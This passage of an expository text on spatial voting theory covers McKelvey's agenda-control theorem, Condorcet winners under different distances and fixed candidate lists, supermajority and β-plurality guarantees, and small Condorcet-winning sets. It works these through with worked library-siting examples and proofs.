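Each move in the table takes the library across the line through two voters' homes, to a site just short of its mirror image. Those two voters are equally far from a site and its exact mirror image, so the new site is closer to both of them than the old one. The general construction for an odd number of voters in the plane works in the same way, with median lines as the mirrors. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, explain it with the yolk, the smallest circle that every median line touches or crosses. Let c be its centre and r its radius.

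1. If there is no winner, r is greater than 0, because the median lines do not all pass through one point. At least three of them are tangent to the circle and surround it.
2. For any point x, at least one of these tangent lines, M, has x and c on the same side and is at least as far from x as from c.
3. If x is at distance h from M, the squared distance from c to the mirror image of x is greater by 4rh than the squared distance from c to x. Since h is at least r, the increase is at least 4r².
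4. A point just short of the mirror image beats x, because the voters on M and beyond it are a majority and all of them are closer to the new point.
5. Repeating these moves takes the outcome as far from c as one likes. Eventually every voter is closer to the intended destination than to the current point, and the destination wins unanimously.

In three dimensions the construction uses at least four median planes instead of three lines. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to any continuous preferences, provided no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Majority votes then connect virtually all pairs of points.

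The chain in the table leaves the triangle between the homes, but a chain of budgets must stay within the permissible divisions. Bulteau and colleagues state that the cycle usually covers almost the entire space in this case too. It can miss some divisions. For example, if three voters each want to spend everything on a different item, the division that gives everything to beer can never win a vote, because no division is farther from the other two voters' ideal points and so neither of them ever prefers it to another.

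### What the theorem predicts

Agenda control is the power to decide which proposals come to a vote and in what order. McKelvey concluded that if there is no winner, a person who has this power and knows everyone's preferences can use a suitable series of proposals to reach any outcome, including one that every voter considers worse than the starting point. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, report that some political scientists thought such results ruled out a science of politics, while others were less worried.

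The theorem proves that such chains exist, but not that anyone will propose the steps or that a group will wander across the space by itself. Feld and colleagues list the conditions a chain relies on, most of which McKelvey recognised. Several of these conditions matter in the example with three homes.

Voters must be willing to vote for small gains. B and C save only 0.4 kilometres each in the first vote. If they ignored savings of less than half a kilometre, the library would not move to (6, 6).

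They must also vote on each proposal as if it were the last. A, B and C would have good reason to reject the first step if they knew the series ended at (30, 3). Shepsle and Weingast studied such foresight in 1984, assuming that the organiser announces the whole agenda in advance and that voters know one another's preferences. Under these assumptions, the organiser cannot obtain any outcome that the status quo covers. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats.

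The order of voting matters as well. In the example, the original site is considered only in the first vote. Under ordinary British and American parliamentary procedure, the status quo enters last, so a proposal must beat it directly to be adopted. The site at (30, 3) would then lose to (3, 3) by three votes to none, however many votes came before.

The number of votes needed to reach a distant outcome depends on how far the electorate is from balance, because one vote can move the outcome at most 2r farther from the centre of the yolk. In the example with three homes, r is 2.9 kilometres. In the town where the northern voter moved 1 kilometre east, r is about 0.25 kilometres, so a chain from the centre to a site 30 kilometres away needs at least about 60 votes. McKelvey's theorem applies after even a tiny departure from Plott's condition, but reaching a distant outcome can then take many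 votes.

The moves must also be large. In the example, each vote takes the library across the line between the homes of the two voters who support the move. If the library could only move continuously, with a majority in favour at every moment, these two voters would stop supporting the move once the library reached that line. Miller credits Schofield (1978) with a theorem that, in the plane, such continuous paths are essentially confined to the Pareto set, which is the convex hull of the voters' ideal points. He adds that people often confuse this theorem with McKelvey's.

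Restricting which proposals can come to a vote can also create stability. If residents vote separately on the library's east–west and north–south positions, the outcome is the median in each direction. For the three homes this is (0, 0), where A lives, and no proposal to change only one coordinate can beat it. But (5, 5), halfway between B and C, would beat it by two votes to one if residents could vote on changing both coordinates at once. If they voted separately on how far north-east and how far south-east to put the library, the outcome would be (5, 5). The stable outcome therefore depends on how the town divides the decision into questions.

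### Reaching a winner that does exist

If there is a Condorcet winner w, however, every vote won by more than half of all voters brings the outcome closer to w, so these votes cannot form a cycle. Suppose more than half of all voters prefer y to x. They are all on y's side of the bisector between x and y, and so is their convex hull. The hull of every majority contains w, so w is also closer to y than to x.

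When the number of voters is odd, w also beats every other option directly, so a group can reach it in one vote. When the number is even, some options may tie with w, as (5, 4) ties with (4, 4) in the example with four homes, and a group that starts at one of these options cannot adopt w in a single vote. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, ask whether the group can reach w in several votes.

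Suppose an even number of voters, at least four, rank options by Euclidean distance from their ideal points. If the ideal points are all different, no three lie on one line, and there is exactly one Condorcet winner, which is neither a voter's ideal point nor on the boundary of the space, then the voters can always be paired so that the segment joining each pair's ideal points passes through the winner. Four voters with ideal points at the corners of a convex quadrilateral satisfy these conditions. Five voters with ideal points at the corners of a regular pentagon and a sixth at its centre do not, because the winner is the sixth voter's ideal point.

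The main step is to move a proposal at right angles onto the line through any such pair. This wins the votes of both members of the pair and of everyone on the far side of the line. Every other pair has one member on each side, so in the plane the move gets the votes of half the electorate plus one.

In the example with four homes, two votes lead from the site (5, 4) to the winner, (4, 4). First, (5, 4) loses three to one to (4.5, 4.5), which is on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (10, 10). Then (4.5, 4.5) loses to (4, 4), also three to one. The second move reaches the winner directly because the two diagonals meet at a right angle.

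If the lines do not meet at right angles, moving back and forth between two of them brings the outcome closer to w without ever reaching it, so the proof needs a different last step. The options that w fails to beat form separate regions, like petals, that touch only at w. Starting near w, a series of votes moves the outcome around w, each time to a point just short of its mirror image in one of the lines. This path eventually passes from one region to another. Between the regions there are options that w beats, so the group can adopt one of these and then adopt w.

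Like McKelvey's theorem, this result describes what a series of votes can achieve if voters are sincere and somebody proposes the right steps. In the example with four homes, a group could move from (5, 4) to (4.5, 4.5) and then approach (4.3, 4.3) through ever smaller changes, each supported by a majority, and never consider (4, 4).

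## A fixed list of candidates

A town can usually build a library only on the few plots it can buy, and voters in an election can choose only among the people who stand. Restricting the candidates to a fixed list can create winners by removing challengers, as happens when the only candidates are the three corners of the equilateral triangle. A point that wins when every location is allowed also wins on any list that includes it.

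On lines and trees, a fixed list of candidates always includes a Condorcet winner among those listed, even if it leaves out the point that would win when any point can be chosen. In the plane with city-block distance, a winner always exists when any point can be chosen, but a list of only three candidates can produce a cycle.

### The candidate nearest the median

Let z be a median point on a line or a separator on a tree, so that no branch at z contains more than half the voters. On a line, the branches are the two sides of z. The point z need not be a candidate. If one candidate is closer to z than every other candidate, that candidate is a Condorcet winner.

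1. Take any rival y. It lies in one of the branches at z, and at least half the voters are outside that branch.
2. Each of these voters v passes z on the way to y, so d(v, y) = d(v, z) + d(z, y).
3. By the triangle inequality, d(v, c) is at most d(v, z) + d(z, c), which is smaller. At least half the voters therefore prefer c, and y cannot beat it.

With an odd number of voters, the voters outside the branch are a majority, so c is the strict Condorcet winner. *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* credits Black with the result for the line. If the five council members who want tax rates of 12, 15, 22, 30 and 45 per cent must choose among 10, 18, 28 and 40, the winner is 18, the option nearest the median of 22. It beats 10 by four votes to one and beats both 28 and 40 by three to two.

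In the earlier town with three roads, four voters live on the north road, three on the east and two on the south. The junction wins if any location can be chosen. Suppose instead that the town owns only three plots, one on each road.

| Plot | Vote against the south plot | Total distance (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km south | – | 44 |
| 3 km north | Loses 4 to 5 | 41 |
| 4 km east | Loses 3 to 6 | 54 |

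The south plot wins because it is nearest the junction, even though its road has the fewest residents. The north plot has a smaller total distance to the residents. On a tree, Condorcet winners coincide with Weber points, which minimize total distance, when any point can be chosen, but the two can differ when the choice is limited to a fixed list.

Two candidates equally near the median may not tie in the vote. Suppose two voters want a tax rate of 20 and a third wants 21, and the only options are 15 and 25. Both options are 5 away from the median, but 25 beats 15 by one vote to none, with two voters indifferent. On a tree, the winner among the tied candidates comes from the branch with the most voters. If that branch has several tied candidates, voters elsewhere are indifferent between them, so one can repeat the argument with that branch's voters alone. Every list of candidates on a tree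 therefore has a Condorcet winner. This means majority votes on a tree never form a cycle, since a list containing only the candidates in the cycle would have no winner.

The proof depends on distances. Single-peaked preferences on a tree also guarantee a Condorcet winner when every node is a candidate, but Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) show in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* that this guarantee can fail when a candidate is deleted. In their example, a central node x is connected to a, b and c. All three voters rank x first, and they rank the others abc, bca and cab. Candidate x wins, but if x is deleted, the votes form Condorcet's cycle, with majorities preferring a to b, b to c and c to a.

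Voters who rank by distance cannot produce these rankings. If they all live at x, they rank the other nodes in the same order. If instead each lives a short way along the road from x to their favourite of the other three, the rankings require contradictory distances: the first voter needs b to be closer to x than c is, the second needs c to be closer than a, and the third needs a to be closer than b.

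### A cycle in the plane

De Azevedo and Hennebelle give an example with candidates a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (−r, −r), and voters at (2, 1/4), (−2, 7/4) and (1/4, −2). For city-block distance, r is 1/2. The last column of the table gives the distances to the median point, which is not one of the candidates.

| Voter | To a | To b | To c | To (1/4, 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1/4) | 1.25 | 2.75 | 3.25 | 1.75 |
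| (−2, 7/4) | 4.75 | 2.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| (1/4, −2) | 2.75 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The voters rank the candidates abc, bca and cab, so a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one.

If any point can be proposed, none beats (1/4, 1/4), because a median point never loses under city-block distance. It beats a and b by two votes to one, and c by one vote to none with two voters indifferent. These three voters therefore lack a winner only because the list excludes that point. Choosing the candidate nearest the median does not produce a winner either. Both a and b are at distance 1 from it, but a loses to c and b loses to a.

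The same example works for every ℓp distance with p at least 1. The ℓp distance between two points is the p-th root of the sum of their absolute coordinate differences, each raised to the power p. City-block distance is the case p = 1, Euclidean distance is p = 2, and largest-coordinate distance is the limit as p grows. De Azevedo and Hennebelle set r to 2^(−1/p), which keeps all three candidates at distance 1 from (0, 0). So r is 1/2 for city-block distance, about 0.71 for Euclidean distance and 1 for largest-coordinate distance.

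However, the cycle persists when c stays fixed, with r = 1/2. The largest coordinate differences to a, b and c are then 1, 2 and 2.5 for the first voter; 3, 2 and 2.25 for the second; and 2, 3 and 1.5 for the third. These give the same three rankings as the city-block distances, and in the plane this agreement means that every p in between gives those rankings too.

To see why, suppose that both the sum of the coordinate differences and the larger difference are smaller for x than for y. If x's smaller difference is no larger than y's, x is closer. Otherwise, going from x to y raises the larger difference by more than it lowers the smaller one, because y has the larger sum. Taking powers magnifies a change in a larger number at least as much as the same change in a smaller number, so x is still closer.

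The fixed list is also why there is no Condorcet winner under largest-coordinate distance, since (3/4, −1) would win if it could be proposed. Under Euclidean distance, three voters whose ideal points are not on one line have no Condorcet winner even when any point can be proposed, so the list is not the cause.

*The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* gives another example meant to produce a cycle for every p, with voters at (9, 0), (0, 9) and (−9, 0) and candidates at (1, −1), (8, 10) and (−9, 9). It fails for city-block distance because the voter at (0, 9) is 9 units from both the second and the third candidate. Those two candidates therefore tie, and the third is a Condorcet winner. Moving the second candidate to (7, 10) fixes the example.

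### When the nearest candidate wins in the plane

If a Condorcet winner w exists under free choice in Euclidean space, a list that omits w usually still has a winner. Suppose c is the candidate closest to w, with no ties, and let y be any other candidate. The voters who do not prefer c to y are on the perpendicular bisector between c and y or on y's side of it. They all lie in an open half-space that excludes w, which contains at most half the voters by the half-space test. At least half the voters therefore prefer c to y, so y cannot beat c.

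De Azevedo and Hennebelle also replace a point with its nearest candidate to study groups of candidates, and they show that this method fails for every other ℓp distance in the plane. Suppose two voters live at (2, 1) and (6, 9), and the only plots are at (9, 5) and (1, 9). The point (4, 5), halfway between the voters, is a Condorcet winner under free choice for all three distances in the table.

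| Distance | From | To (9, 5) | To (1, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-block | Halfway point | 5 | 7 |
| | Voter at (2, 1) | 11 | 9 |
| | Voter at (6, 9) | 7 | 5 |
| Largest-coordinate | Halfway point | 5 | 4 |
| | Voter at (2, 1) | 7 | 8 |
| | Voter at (6, 9) | 4 | 5 |

With city-block distance, (9, 5) is nearer the halfway point, but both voters prefer (1, 9). With largest-coordinate distance, (1, 9) is nearer the halfway point, but both voters prefer (9, 5). With Euclidean distance, each voter is equally far from the two plots, and so is the halfway point.

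Ties can also make the Euclidean rule fail. With r about 0.71, the three candidates in the cycle are all at Euclidean distance 1 from (0, 0). If four voters with ideal point (0, 0) join the original three, they form a majority of the seven, so (0, 0) wins when any point can be chosen. When the list contains only a, b and c, these four voters are indifferent, so the other three decide every contest and the cycle returns. Under the stricter way of counting, where beating a candidate requires more than half of all voters, two votes out of seven would not be enough and no candidate would lose.

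### Any rankings can come from distances

With enough dimensions, distances can produce any set of rankings without ties, including the ones that form this cycle. *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* proves this with a construction that works for every ℓp distance.

The construction uses one coordinate for each of the m candidates. Candidate i has the value 2m on axis i and 0 on the others. A voter's value on axis i is m minus the rank that the voter gives candidate i, so it is m − 1 for the favourite and 0 for the last choice. For Condorcet's cycle, the three candidates are at (6, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 6).

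| Ranking | Ideal point | City-block distances to a, b, c | Largest-coordinate distances to a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | (2, 1, 0) | 5, 7, 9 | 4, 5, 6 |
| bca | (0, 2, 1) | 9, 5, 7 | 6, 4, 5 |
| cab | (1, 0, 2) | 7, 9, 5 | 5, 6, 4 |

The construction always works. If a voter ranks candidate i above candidate k, the voter's value s on axis i is greater than their value t on axis k. The voter's coordinate differences from the two candidates are the same on every other axis. On axes i and k, the differences are 2m − s and t for candidate i, and s and 2m − t for candidate k. Since 2m − s is less than 2m − t, and t is less than s, candidate i is closer whatever the value of p.

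Coordinates are not necessary. The artificial space that produced Condorcet's cycle from distances of 4, 5 and 6 extends to m candidates. Each voter is at distance m + 1 from their first choice, m + 2 from their second, and so on up to 2m from their last, and every other pair of points is 2m apart.

Assuming that voters rank a fixed list by some distance therefore does not restrict the results of pairwise votes at all, so any cycle can occur. By McGarvey's theorem of 1953, which Elkind and colleagues cite, every pattern of pairwise winners comes from some set of rankings. For each pair in which x should beat y, the proof uses two voters who both rank x immediately above y. One puts this pair first, the other puts it last, and they rank the remaining candidates in opposite orders. Their votes cancel out in every contest except x against y, so all the voters together produce the chosen pattern.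 The construction above then turns their rankings into distances.

### How many dimensions this takes

The construction uses as many dimensions as there are candidates, but fewer are often enough. Elkind and colleagues describe a placement by Bogomolnaia and Laslier that uses one dimension per voter. Each voter is placed far out on their own axis, and each candidate's coordinate on that axis is minus the rank the voter gives it. This works for Euclidean distance. It fails for city-block distance because each candidate would be equally far from every voter, so all voters would have the same ranking. *Multidimensional Manhattan Preferences* (2022) uses other placements to show that n dimensions are also enough for n voters under city-block distance, and that m − 1 are enough for m candidates.

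If d voters rank d candidates in the same circular order, each starting from a different candidate, no placement of voters and candidates in (d − 2)-dimensional Euclidean space produces their rankings. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (2022) reports a general theorem by Bogomolnaia and Laslier, which implies that a hundred voters ranking ten candidates may need nine dimensions but never more.

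In a space with few dimensions, only some sets of rankings are possible. Four candidates on a line have six midpoints between pairs, which divide the line into at most seven intervals. Voters in the same interval have the same ranking, so at most seven of the 24 possible rankings can occur together. In the plane, the maximum is 18 for Euclidean distance. Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2022) prove in *Euclidean preferences in the plane under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms* that it is 19 for city-block and largest-coordinate distance. In three dimensions, all 24 can occur together under Euclidean or city-block distance.

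Escoffier and colleagues also find a limit on how many different candidates voters can rank last. On a line, the limit is two, the candidates at the ends. In the plane with largest-coordinate distance, it is four, however long the list, because a voter's farthest candidate must be the one farthest north, south, east or west. Rotating the map gives the same limit for city-block distance. Euclidean distance in the plane has no such limit, because if the candidates stand on a circle, a voter directly opposite any one of them ranks that candidate last.

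These limits affect how badly the best candidate on a list can lose, but they do not prevent cycles in the plane. Under each of the three distances, three candidates can be placed in the plane so that all six rankings of them occur, including the three that form Condorcet's cycle. Low dimension alone guarantees a winner only on a line, while trees guarantee one because of their shape.

*The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* notes that arbitrary rankings may need many dimensions but that only a few seem to matter in practice, citing a study in which a small number explained German electoral data well. Two dimensions are still enough for there to be no Condorcet winner, since three voters and three candidates in a plane can produce the cycle of a, b and c.

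## Guarantees when no Condorcet winner exists

When three residents whose homes form a triangle choose a site for a library, there is no Condorcet winner if they measure distance in a straight line and may propose any site. They can make their choice more stable by requiring more than a bare majority to change it, or by disregarding rival sites that are only slightly closer. A town can also open several branches, so that most residents have one nearby, or compare each new proposal only with the site it already has.

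### Larger majorities

Suppose a challenger replaces the current choice only if more than a share q of all voters prefer it. In Euclidean space with d dimensions, setting q = d/(d + 1) guarantees that there is some choice no challenger can replace. This threshold is one half on a line, two thirds in the plane and three quarters in three dimensions.

When no Condorcet winner exists, choosing a centrepoint still limits how many voters can prefer any challenger. *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences* (Crès and Tvede, 2025) states the theorem that for any n points in d dimensions, there is a point x, called a centrepoint, such that every closed half-space containing x contains at least n/(d + 1) of the points. If a town chooses a centrepoint x of its voters' ideal points, the voters who prefer any given challenger lie in an open half-space that excludes x. The rest of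 the space is a closed half-space that contains x, so at least n/(d + 1) voters do not prefer the challenger.

Such a point exists by Helly's theorem, which guarantees that a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions has a common point if every d + 1 of them have one.

1. Take every group with more than dn/(d + 1) voters, and the convex hull of its ideal points.
2. Each group leaves out fewer than n/(d + 1) voters, so d + 1 groups together leave out fewer than n. At least one voter belongs to all of them, and their hulls have that voter's ideal point in common.
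3. By Helly's theorem, all the hulls share a point x. An open half-space that excludes x cannot contain one of these groups, because it would also contain the group's hull and therefore x.

No smaller share works for every electorate. Suppose d + 1 voters are at the corners of a d-dimensional simplex, which is a triangle in two dimensions and a tetrahedron in three. Any site x lies off at least one face, and moving it to the nearest point in the plane of that face brings it closer to the d voters at that face's corners. Crès and Tvede give the example of dividing a cake, where for any division there is another that everyone except one person prefers. If ten people divide the cake, a division is safe only if changing it takes all ten votes.

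The Simpson–Kramer point is the option whose strongest challenger wins the smallest share of voters. It is named after Simpson and Kramer, who studied it in 1969 and 1977. For five voters at the corners of a regular pentagon, the centre is such a point, since it loses by no more than three votes to two. If a change requires four votes, no challenger can replace the centre or any other site inside the smaller pentagon enclosed by the five diagonals.

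The worst cases place a few voters far apart. In 1988 Caplin and Nalebuff showed that, under two assumptions, some option is unbeaten in any number of dimensions if defeating an option takes a 64 per cent majority. The first is that preferences are intermediate, meaning that if two voters prefer x to y, so does any voter whose characteristics lie between theirs. Euclidean distance satisfies this because the voters who prefer x to y fill a half-space. The second is about how voters are spread, and it holds if they occupy a convex region and their density is concave, so that the density halfway between two places is at least the average of the densities at those places.

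Under these assumptions, no challenger wins the supermajority needed to defeat the mean of the ideal points. If the population is spread evenly over a convex region in d dimensions, Grünbaum's theorem implies that any hyperplane through the mean leaves at least (d/(d + 1))^d of the population on each side, so a challenger wins at most 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d. In the plane, the worst region is a triangle. A line through its mean, parallel to one side, cuts off a smaller triangle with two thirds of the height and four ninths of the area. A challenger placed a short distance from the mean, directly toward that side, wins almost five ninths of the voters, or about 56 per cent.

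A concave density in d dimensions is the projection of a uniform distribution over a convex region in d + 1 dimensions, the region under the density's graph, so the formula applies with d + 1 in place of d. In both cases the share rises towards 1 − 1/e, about 63.2 per cent, as the number of dimensions grows.

This result does not cover an electorate concentrated in three towns at the corners of a triangle, which may need the full two-thirds majority. It also describes a large population, so it does not cover a committee of three people, who form a triangle even if they come from an evenly populated region.

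### Larger majorities and a fixed list

In the Euclidean plane, a fixed list of candidates does not raise the required share above two thirds. De Azevedo and Hennebelle choose the candidate nearest the centrepoint. As with the candidate nearest a Condorcet winner, the supporters of any rival lie in an open half-plane that excludes the centrepoint, so they make up at most two thirds of the electorate. Votes that require more than two thirds therefore cannot form a cycle in the plane, because every candidate on a list of only the options in the cycle would lose to another.

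With city-block or largest-coordinate distance, the share rises from one half to three quarters when the town has to use a list. The following example with four voters and four candidates shows that a list's share can be as high as three quarters under largest-coordinate distance.

| Voter | To a = (2, 1) | To b = (−1, 2) | To c = (−2, −1) | To d = (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
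| (−4, 3) | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| (−3, −4) | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| (4, −3) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Here a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, each by three votes to one. Rotating the map 45 degrees gives the same result for city-block distance.

To prove that no list is worse, suppose that each candidate had a rival that more than three quarters of the voters preferred.

1. Move from any candidate to such a rival, then to a rival of that one, and so on. Because the list is finite, the moves eventually form a cycle. Consider only the candidates in this cycle.
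2. With largest-coordinate distance in the plane, at most four candidates can be anyone's last choice, one for each compass direction.
3. If a voter ranks c last, that voter prefers the candidate that c replaced in the cycle. Fewer than a quarter of the voters have this preference, because more than three quarters prefer c.
4. At most four candidates are therefore last choices, each for fewer than a quarter of the voters. But every voter has a last choice, so this is impossible.

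For largest-coordinate distance in d dimensions, the same argument gives a share of (2d − 1)/(2d), because there are 2d directions instead of four. De Azevedo and Hennebelle show that the limits of two thirds and three quarters in the plane are also exact when voters must choose one of themselves.

For any share of the vote below 100 per cent, there is a metric space in which every candidate can lose to another who receives more than that share. If m voters rank m candidates in the same circular order, each starting from a different candidate, every candidate loses to another by m − 1 votes to one. Distances in a space with enough dimensions can produce these rankings for any m.

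### Discounting the distance to the choice

A rival often wins by being only slightly closer to its supporters. In the earlier chain of votes that took the library far outside the triangle, the first move saved its two supporters 0.4 kilometres out of 7.6. Aronov, de Berg, Gudmundsson and Horton (2020) proposed that a voter should support a rival only if its distance is less than β times the distance to the chosen option, where β is at most 1. With β = 0.9, for example, the rival must be more than 10 per cent closer. A choice is a β-plurality point if no rival wins the support of more than half the voters under this rule. With β = 1, such a point is a Condorcet winner.

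Filtser and Filtser prove that every electorate in every metric space has a β-plurality point for β = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Their proof chooses a point for which the smallest radius that takes in at least half the voters is as small as possible, then uses the fact that β(2 + β) = 1 to show that this point qualifies.

1. If D is at most (1 + β)R, consider the voters who live at least R from q. They are at least half the electorate, because no circle of radius less than R takes in half the voters. For such a voter v, the distance to p is at most D + d(q, v), which is at most (2 + β) d(q, v). Multiplying by β gives β d(p, v) ≤ d(q, v), so v does not support q.
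2. If D is greater than (1 + β)R, consider the voters within R of p, who are also at least half the electorate. Each of them is at least D − R from q, which is more than βR and therefore more than β times their distance to p. They do not support q either.

The proof also works when the town must choose from a fixed list of sites, if p is the listed site with the smallest radius. Requiring a supermajority gives no comparable guarantee, because the share needed can be arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

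On a ring road the exact value of β is 1/2. In the earlier example with three equally spaced voters, whichever site is chosen, some rival is half as far from two of them. To show that β = 1/2 is always achievable, Filtser and Filtser choose p as before. A rival q at distance D from p attracts only voters between 2D/3 and 2D from p in q's direction, a stretch of length 4D/3. If D is less than 1.5R, this stretch is shorter than 2R, so it contains fewer than half the voters. If D is at least 1.5R, everyone within R of p stays with p. They also prove that no network with a loop can guarantee more than 1/2 when any point on the roads can be chosen.

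For three voters at the corners of an equilateral triangle in the Euclidean plane, the best choice is the centre. The midpoint of a side is √3/2, or about 0.866, times as far from two of the voters as the centre is, and no rival reduces the distance for two voters by a larger proportion. Aronov and colleagues proved that every electorate in the plane has a β-plurality point with β = √3/2. In d dimensions, they proved a lower bound on β of 1/√d, which approaches zero as d grows. Filtser and Filtser later proved a lower bound of 0.557 for every d.

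Crès and Tvede prove a much better bound, although they do not use the term β-plurality. In one version of their model, considering a new option takes effort in proportion to its distance, so a voter supports it only if it is closer by a fixed factor, as with β. Their theorem then implies that a β-plurality point exists for every β below √((d + 1)/(2d)). This bound is 0.866 in the plane and 0.816 in three dimensions, and it never falls below 0.707 in any dimension.

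Their proof looks at the directions from a site x to the challengers that would defeat it.

1. Two winning challengers y and z each have the support of more than half the voters, so they share a supporter v. Since y and z are both less than β d(x, v) from v, their directions from x are each within an angle arcsin β of the direction to v. The angle between the two directions is therefore less than 2 arcsin β.
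2. Jung's theorem says how small a ball can hold a set of points when no two of them are far apart. With β below the stated bound, it implies that all the winning challengers lie strictly on one side of some hyperplane through x.
3. If every site had a winning challenger, a fixed-point theorem of Gale and Mas-Colell would imply that some site lies in the convex hull of its own winning challengers. This contradicts the previous step, so some site has none.

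| Space, with free choice | β-plurality points always exist for β below | Some electorate has none for β above |
|---|---|---|
| Line or tree | 1 | – |
| Plane, city-block or largest-coordinate | 1 | – |
| Plane, Euclidean | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| Three dimensions, Euclidean | 0.816 | 0.866 |
| Any number of dimensions, Euclidean | 0.707 | 0.866 |
| Ring | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any metric space | 0.414 | 0.5 |

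Crès and Tvede conjecture that 0.866 is the right value in every dimension and that three voters are the worst case. If so, high-dimensional Euclidean space would be no worse than the plane by this standard, although it is much worse by the supermajority standard. For any three voters in a Euclidean space, the Weber point achieves 0.866. If the voters form a triangle with all angles below 120 degrees, the directions from the Weber point to the voters are 120 degrees apart, so no rival can lie in a direction less than 60 degrees from two of them.

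A modest amount of uncertainty could produce a factor of 0.866. Suppose voters know an option's position only to within a certain percentage of its distance from them, and support a change only if they are sure it brings the outcome closer. In the plane, an uncertainty of just over 7 per cent is enough to guarantee a stable choice. Electorates usually need less uncertainty than this. For 100 random voters on a sphere with very many dimensions, Crès and Tvede show that the average ideal point is stable for β up to about 0.995.

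### Electing a small group

Elkind, Lang and Saffidine proposed in 2011 that a group of candidates could replace the single winner. A group is a Condorcet-winning set if, for each candidate outside it, at most half the voters prefer that candidate to every member. In Condorcet's cycle, where three voters rank the candidates abc, bca and cab, any two candidates form such a set. For example, a and b do because only the voter who ranks c first prefers c to both of them, and the other pairs work by symmetry.

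Elkind and colleagues found elections in which the smallest Condorcet winning set has three candidates. They also showed that with m candidates, a set of about log₂ m is always enough. Some candidate beats at least half of the others, so one can add it to the set, remove everyone that candidate beats, and repeat. Later work lowered the bound to 32, regardless of m, and then to 6. Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025) proved in *A few good choices* that five candidates are enough in every election.

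Song and colleagues derive the bound of five candidates from a model of a market in which voters spend random incomes on candidates. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026) give a shorter version of the proof in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*. In their version, a lottery draws a candidate, and a voter's score for any candidate is the probability that the voter prefers that candidate to the one drawn.

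1. Fix a threshold t between 0 and 1. Under any lottery, the drawn candidate has a score above t with a given voter at most a share 1 − t of the time. On average, therefore, at most a share 1 − t of the voters score the drawn candidate above t.
2. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem provides a lottery that draws only those candidates whom the most voters score above t. No candidate can then exceed the average, so for every candidate at most a share 1 − t of the voters give a score above t.
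3. Draw k candidates from this lottery. Say that a voter is content with the group if it has a member such that the voter scores everyone they like better than that member above t. One draw fails to achieve this with probability at most t, so all k draws fail with probability at most t^k. Some group of at most k candidates therefore leaves at most a share t^k of the voters discontented.
4. A voter who prefers an outsider to the whole group is either discontented or scores the outsider above t. Such voters are at most a share 1 − t + t^k of the electorate.

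For k = 5 and t of about 0.67, this share is 46.5 per cent. For k = 4, the best value of t gives 52.8 per cent, which is slightly too high. *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* (2026) still lists three, four and five as possible values for the smallest number of candidates that is enough for every election. De Azevedo and Hennebelle report that computations by Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that four are enough, while *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* conjectures three. The answer is the same for elections in general metric spaces, since distances can produce any set of rankings.

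In the Euclidean plane, there is always a group of at most four candidates such that no candidate outside it is preferred to every member by more than half the voters. De Azevedo and Hennebelle start from de Berg and van Wordragen's theorem that, for any set of voters in the plane, there are four points such that every convex region containing more than half the voters contains at least one of them. These points need not be candidates, so the proof replaces each with its nearest candidate. For any candidate c outside the resulting group, the locations closer to c than to every member form an intersection of half-planes, which is convex. This region contains none of the four points, since each is at least as close to its nearest candidate as to c, so it holds at most half the voters. The replacement works in any number of dimensions, but the four-point theorem holds only in the plane.

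Replacing a point with its nearest candidate does not work for city-block distance. An early version of *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* claimed that three candidates are enough for city-block and largest-coordinate distance in the plane, but Louis-Roy Langevin found an error. The current version proves that four are enough. For city-block distance, the proof uses the candidate nearest the median point in each of the four quarters formed by the north–south and east–west lines through that point.

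In the north-eastern quarter, let c₁ be the chosen candidate and c any other. Suppose c is a blocks farther east than c₁ and b blocks farther north, where either number may be negative. Since c is at least as far from the median point, a + b ≥ 0, so a ≥ |b| or b ≥ |a|. If a ≥ |b|, every voter who does not live east of the median must travel a blocks farther east to reach c than to reach c₁, and saves at most a blocks north or south. These voters are at least half the electorate, so c cannot beat c₁. If b ≥ |a|, the same argument applies to the voters who do not live north of the median.

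The proof shows more than the definition requires, because for each outsider there is a single member of the group who holds it off. When voters can rank candidates in any order, no fixed number of candidates is always enough to do this. Song and colleagues report that a fixed number is enough if a member needs only 49 per cent of the voters against each outsider, but the best upper bound on that number so far is 3,927.

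A group of two is enough if some point in the plane is equally far from all the candidates. This holds for every distance that comes from a norm, including the three used here. De Azevedo and Hennebelle use the fact that the candidates then lie on a circle, or on the corresponding shape for another distance. If at least half the voters rank the same candidate first, that candidate and any other form the group. Otherwise, they pick any candidate, go clockwise adding up first choices, and stop at the candidate who brings the total above half. These two candidates divide the others into two stretches, neither with more than half of the first choices. A voter who prefers an outsider to both of them must have a favourite in the same stretch as that outsider.

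### Choosing among the voters

In peer selection, the candidates are the voters themselves. In the earlier town with homes at (1, 5), (2, 1), (4, 7), (6, 3) and (9, 2), no resident is a Condorcet winner under city-block distance. The resident at (1, 5) beats the one at (6, 3), who beats the one at (2, 1), who beats the one at (1, 5), each by three votes to two. The resident at (6, 3) also beats the other two. The median point, (4, 3), would win, but it isn't a candidate because nobody lives there.

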